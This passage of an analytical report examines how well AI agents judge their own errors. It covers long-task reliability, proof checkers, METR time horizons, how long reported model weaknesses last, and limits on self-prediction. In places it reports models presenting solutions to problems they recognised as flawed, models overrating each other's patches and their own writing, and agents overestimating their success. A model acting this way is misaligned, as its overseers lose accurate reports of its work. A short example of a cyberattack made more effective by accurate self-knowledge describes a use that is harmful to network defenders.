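| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Catching nine in ten errors lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Making a tenth as many errors has the same effect, so more accurate models can handle longer tasks even if they are no better at judging themselves.

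The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that one uncaught error ruins the task. Real tasks often depart from these assumptions in ways that make success more likely. Lin and colleagues found that errors can cluster in the same attempts, so more attempts are free of errors than independence predicts. An agent can also correct some errors later, and others don't affect the result.

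The assumptions about catching errors are more generous, since the agent always fixes the errors it catches and never suspects a correct step. If it also suspected 20% of its correct steps, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each real error over 100 steps. If it then redid every suspected step once, with the usual 1% chance of error, it would complete the task 74% of the time instead of 90%. The false alarms would also add about a fifth to the work.

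On long tasks, an agent's ability to tell which of its steps are wrong (discrimination) matters more than whether its confidence matches its average accuracy (calibration). An agent that knows it gets 1% of its steps wrong, but not which ones, is perfectly calibrated and still fails 63% of the time on a task that requires 100 correct steps. Studies commonly find that recalibration corrects average confidence without improving discrimination, so it is unlikely to help much on long tasks.

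### Checks from outside the model

An agent can use outside checks to catch its errors instead of relying on its own judgment. A compiler can reject faulty code, a test can show that a program gives the wrong output, and a second model can review the work. The strictest outside check is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, regardless of how confident the model is.

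AI systems produced several major results with such checks in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on October 18 and a version in the formal language Lean followed the next day. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. That proof also came with a Lean version. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and that this result came with a Lean version too.

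These problems were unfamiliar, since nobody had solved them before. The results show that a system can handle such problems without reliably recognizing its own errors, provided that something else finds them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many geometry problems it would solve, but in mathematics this mistake mostly wastes computing time, because a checker rejects failed proofs however confident the model was.

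A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows how much checking a model can leave to a proof checker such as Lean. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If one line in a million of the longer version had been wrong, there would have been about 17 mistakes, and no model could be expected to find them all by rereading its own work.

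But outside checks have limits. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. Tests detect only the faults someone thought to test for. A second model may share the first one's mistakes, as GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro did when they overrated each other's patches.

The agent must also act on what it finds. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes models that detect a flaw in a problem and still report a solution. The study paired each consistent problem with a flawed version. In three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed versions, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28. Both models rejected most of the impossible problems, but a single run can be misleading about how reliably they do so.

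Other checks come too late. For example, an agent can't test whether deleting a database is safe by deleting it. It needs a good estimate of the risk before it acts, because a wrong one can do lasting harm.

Better self-knowledge could also make some kinds of misuse more effective. In the cyberattack example from Barkan and colleagues, a failed step alerts the defenders. Suppose an agent has ten ways to enter a network, three of them work, and one failure ends the attack. An agent that chooses at random gets in 30% of the time, while an agent with the same hacking skill that can always tell which methods will work gets in every time.

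### Progress on checkable and open-ended work

Agents keep improving at long tasks, which they would not do if undetected errors were a hard barrier. The research organization METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

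A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. Suppose, as a simplification, that it is equally likely to make a fatal error in each hour of work. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than half an hour. Someone who needs 99% reliability has to give it much shorter tasks or find out which attempts failed.

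On the same assumption, catching 90% of fatal errors would make the horizon ten times as long. At the pace METR reports, the horizon would grow that much in about a year even if models got no better at catching errors. Poor self-assessment can therefore considerably limit what models can do at any given time without stopping progress.

Progress is much less clear on tasks that have no automatic check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe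 a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

One test of open-ended judgment is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the best model may have been hardly better than chance. Newer models have shown no improvement on this test. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two of them scored near 50% and one scored below it.

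An agent that can't tell a good proposal from a bad one will probably also have trouble noticing that its own proposal is bad. But the models in *TASTE* judged other people's work, so the test measures research judgment in general. Poor research judgment would limit even a model that knew exactly how poor its judgment was.

Models may be weak at open-ended work, and at judging their own open-ended work, because neither gets enough training. Reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics because a program can check the results, but developers find it hard to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Training for accurate confidence also requires results that can be checked, so nobody can calculate the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues for a research plan that can't be graded. If lack of training explains both weaknesses, poor self-assessment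 isn't necessarily the cause of the poor results.

Records of AI agents in real research also show uneven progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed company researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Developers can test code, so the 25% figure suggests that a task can be checkable and still be hard for an agent.

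These success rates correspond to a time horizon of a few hours, far below METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatically scored benchmarks favor tidy tasks and so overstate how well agents do at real work. He also notes that OpenAI's own time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Still, agents at OpenAI doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months.

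Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

These results could arise because agents often fail to notice their mistakes, or because they lack knowledge of the organization, misunderstand the task or have poor research judgment. To separate these causes, a study would have to record an agent's confidence throughout real work and then measure how much more it achieved when someone pointed out its errors. The coding studies that recorded confidence found that agents overestimate their success, but did not measure how many more tasks the agents would have completed with accurate estimates.

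### How long reported weaknesses last

A weakness in today's models may disappear from the next ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect by release date. They called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

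By that standard, 22 of the 50 claims had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Most of the expired claims described failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. In a 2023 study, 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Models also became much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it.

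UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that the claims that expired lasted about 16 months on average after publication. This average excludes the 28 claims that haven't expired, so a typical weakness lasts longer. People also keep using older models. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, says in the article that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models.

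Preferences and judgments tended to last longer than failures of ability. One of the three effects that grew stronger was a model's preference for its own writing when it acts as a judge. This is the finding closest to self-assessment, and it is a bad sign for anyone who relies on a model to review its own work. But seven of the ten claims about models as judges weakened or expired. The study therefore supports optimism about many errors, but somewhat less about a model's opinion of its own work.

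Past improvement also can't show that every weakness will go away. Judging whether they all will requires examining the arguments that some limits are permanent.

### The case against the architecture

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues in detail that neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence, focusing on how they connect to the world and how they learn.

Sublime argues that a network can only do what its designers built it to do, because its input and output layers have a fixed format, and changing that format means training again from scratch. Gradient-based learning, which adjusts the connections step by step to reduce error, needs a smooth measure of success. Sublime argues that this requirement rules out many tasks, as well as learning from explicit rules and symbols. He also argues that extra training brings diminishing returns, so repeated rounds of self-improvement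 must eventually stop.

Sublime lists self-awareness as an optional property of AGI and says it is probably unnecessary. The paper mentions that chatbots state false answers with great certainty, and that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes couldn't tell whether it was winning or losing. But it also says that DeepMind's AlphaGo could estimate its chance of winning after each move in Go. AlphaGo also used a neural network, combined with a search program, so the AlphaStar example can't show a flaw that all neural networks share.

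Several of the paper's claims have not held up. Sublime called it "absolutely impossible" for a network to connect to systems outside its design. A language model still outputs only tokens, but tokens can form commands, so an agent with a command line can operate any program it can reach. Adding a new kind of input doesn't always require starting over, either. DeepMind's Flamingo had already added images to a trained language model in 2022 by training new connecting layers and leaving the original model unchanged. Models trained with gradients also wrote the Lean proofs of October 2026, which consist entirely of symbols and strict rules.

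The argument about diminishing returns has a gap. Sublime defines a quantity L that is positive when a trained network can handle more problems than its training examples covered. As the number of examples grows without limit, L is supposed to approach zero:

$$\lim_{S\to\infty}L=0$$

Here S is the size of the training set relative to the complexity of the problem or of the model. Sublime takes this to mean that improvement will stop. But once the examples cover every problem of interest, L must be zero because there is nothing left to generalize to, so a network with L = 0 may be able to solve all of them. The argument also assumes a fixed architecture, whereas developers keep changing theirs.

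Sublime does raise the open question of how to detect when a usually reliable system fails. The methods in the previous two sections are partial answers.

Researchers still make similar claims about the architecture. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* reports on a February 2026 study that traces "reasoning failures" to the design of language models. The models lose track of information they need and get apparently simple problems wrong. Some of these failures may well be structural, but others have faded without a change to the basic design. Queen and Zou classified five of nine claims about reasoning as expired.

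Many researchers think that people form confidence by evaluating the information behind a decision a second time. Steyvers and Peters write that a language model may not do this unless its architecture includes such a step or it is prompted to take one. A developer can add the step by running the model again on its own answer, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(True).

Engineers can also change the other architectural limits on self-assessment. Current models don't receive their own output probabilities, but software can put them in the next prompt, along with a probe's estimate of the chance of error. These additions give a model more access to its own states, though neither guarantees good judgment.

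### What mathematics rules out

Some limits are permanent because they follow from a proof. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved one in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). For certain problems, a stable and accurate network exists, but no algorithm can find it, however much data or computing power is available. When the University of Cambridge announced the result, it said that people usually recognize their mistakes and AI systems don't.

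The proof limits how accurate a trained network can be on particular problems. For some problems, a network that is right to three digits exists, but no training algorithm can produce one with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach two digits, though no fixed amount of data is always enough, and it can reach one digit with few examples. Colbrook and colleagues also identified conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks.

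A simpler problem shows how a right answer can exist but be impossible to compute. Suppose two suppliers each quote an exact price with infinitely many digits, and a buyer has to name the cheaper supplier after reading as many digits as necessary. If the first thousand digits are identical, the difference may come at the next digit, much later, or never. If the buyer stops while the digits still match, any answer could be wrong, because a tiny difference in the unread digits could make either supplier the cheaper one.

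The theorem of Colbrook and colleagues restricts every algorithm that tries to compute the networks, whether a neural network, a conventional program or a person with a pencil carries it out. People would have an advantage only if human thought could do something that no algorithm can, and the theorem gives no evidence of that. The work takes up a problem that the mathematician Steve Smale posed about the limits of human and machine intelligence.

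The theorem also isn't about confidence. Colbrook said in the announcement that for many AI systems "there's no way of knowing when they're more confident or less confident", but that was a comment on the systems of the time. Later experiments found useful, if imperfect, signals of confidence in language models' answers and activations.

Perfect self-prediction is impossible for a simpler reason. A person who must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" will be wrong either way, because saying no makes the correct answer yes, and saying yes makes it no. A neural network can't answer correctly either, however well it knows itself. Since people fail this test, human-level general intelligence can't depend on passing it.
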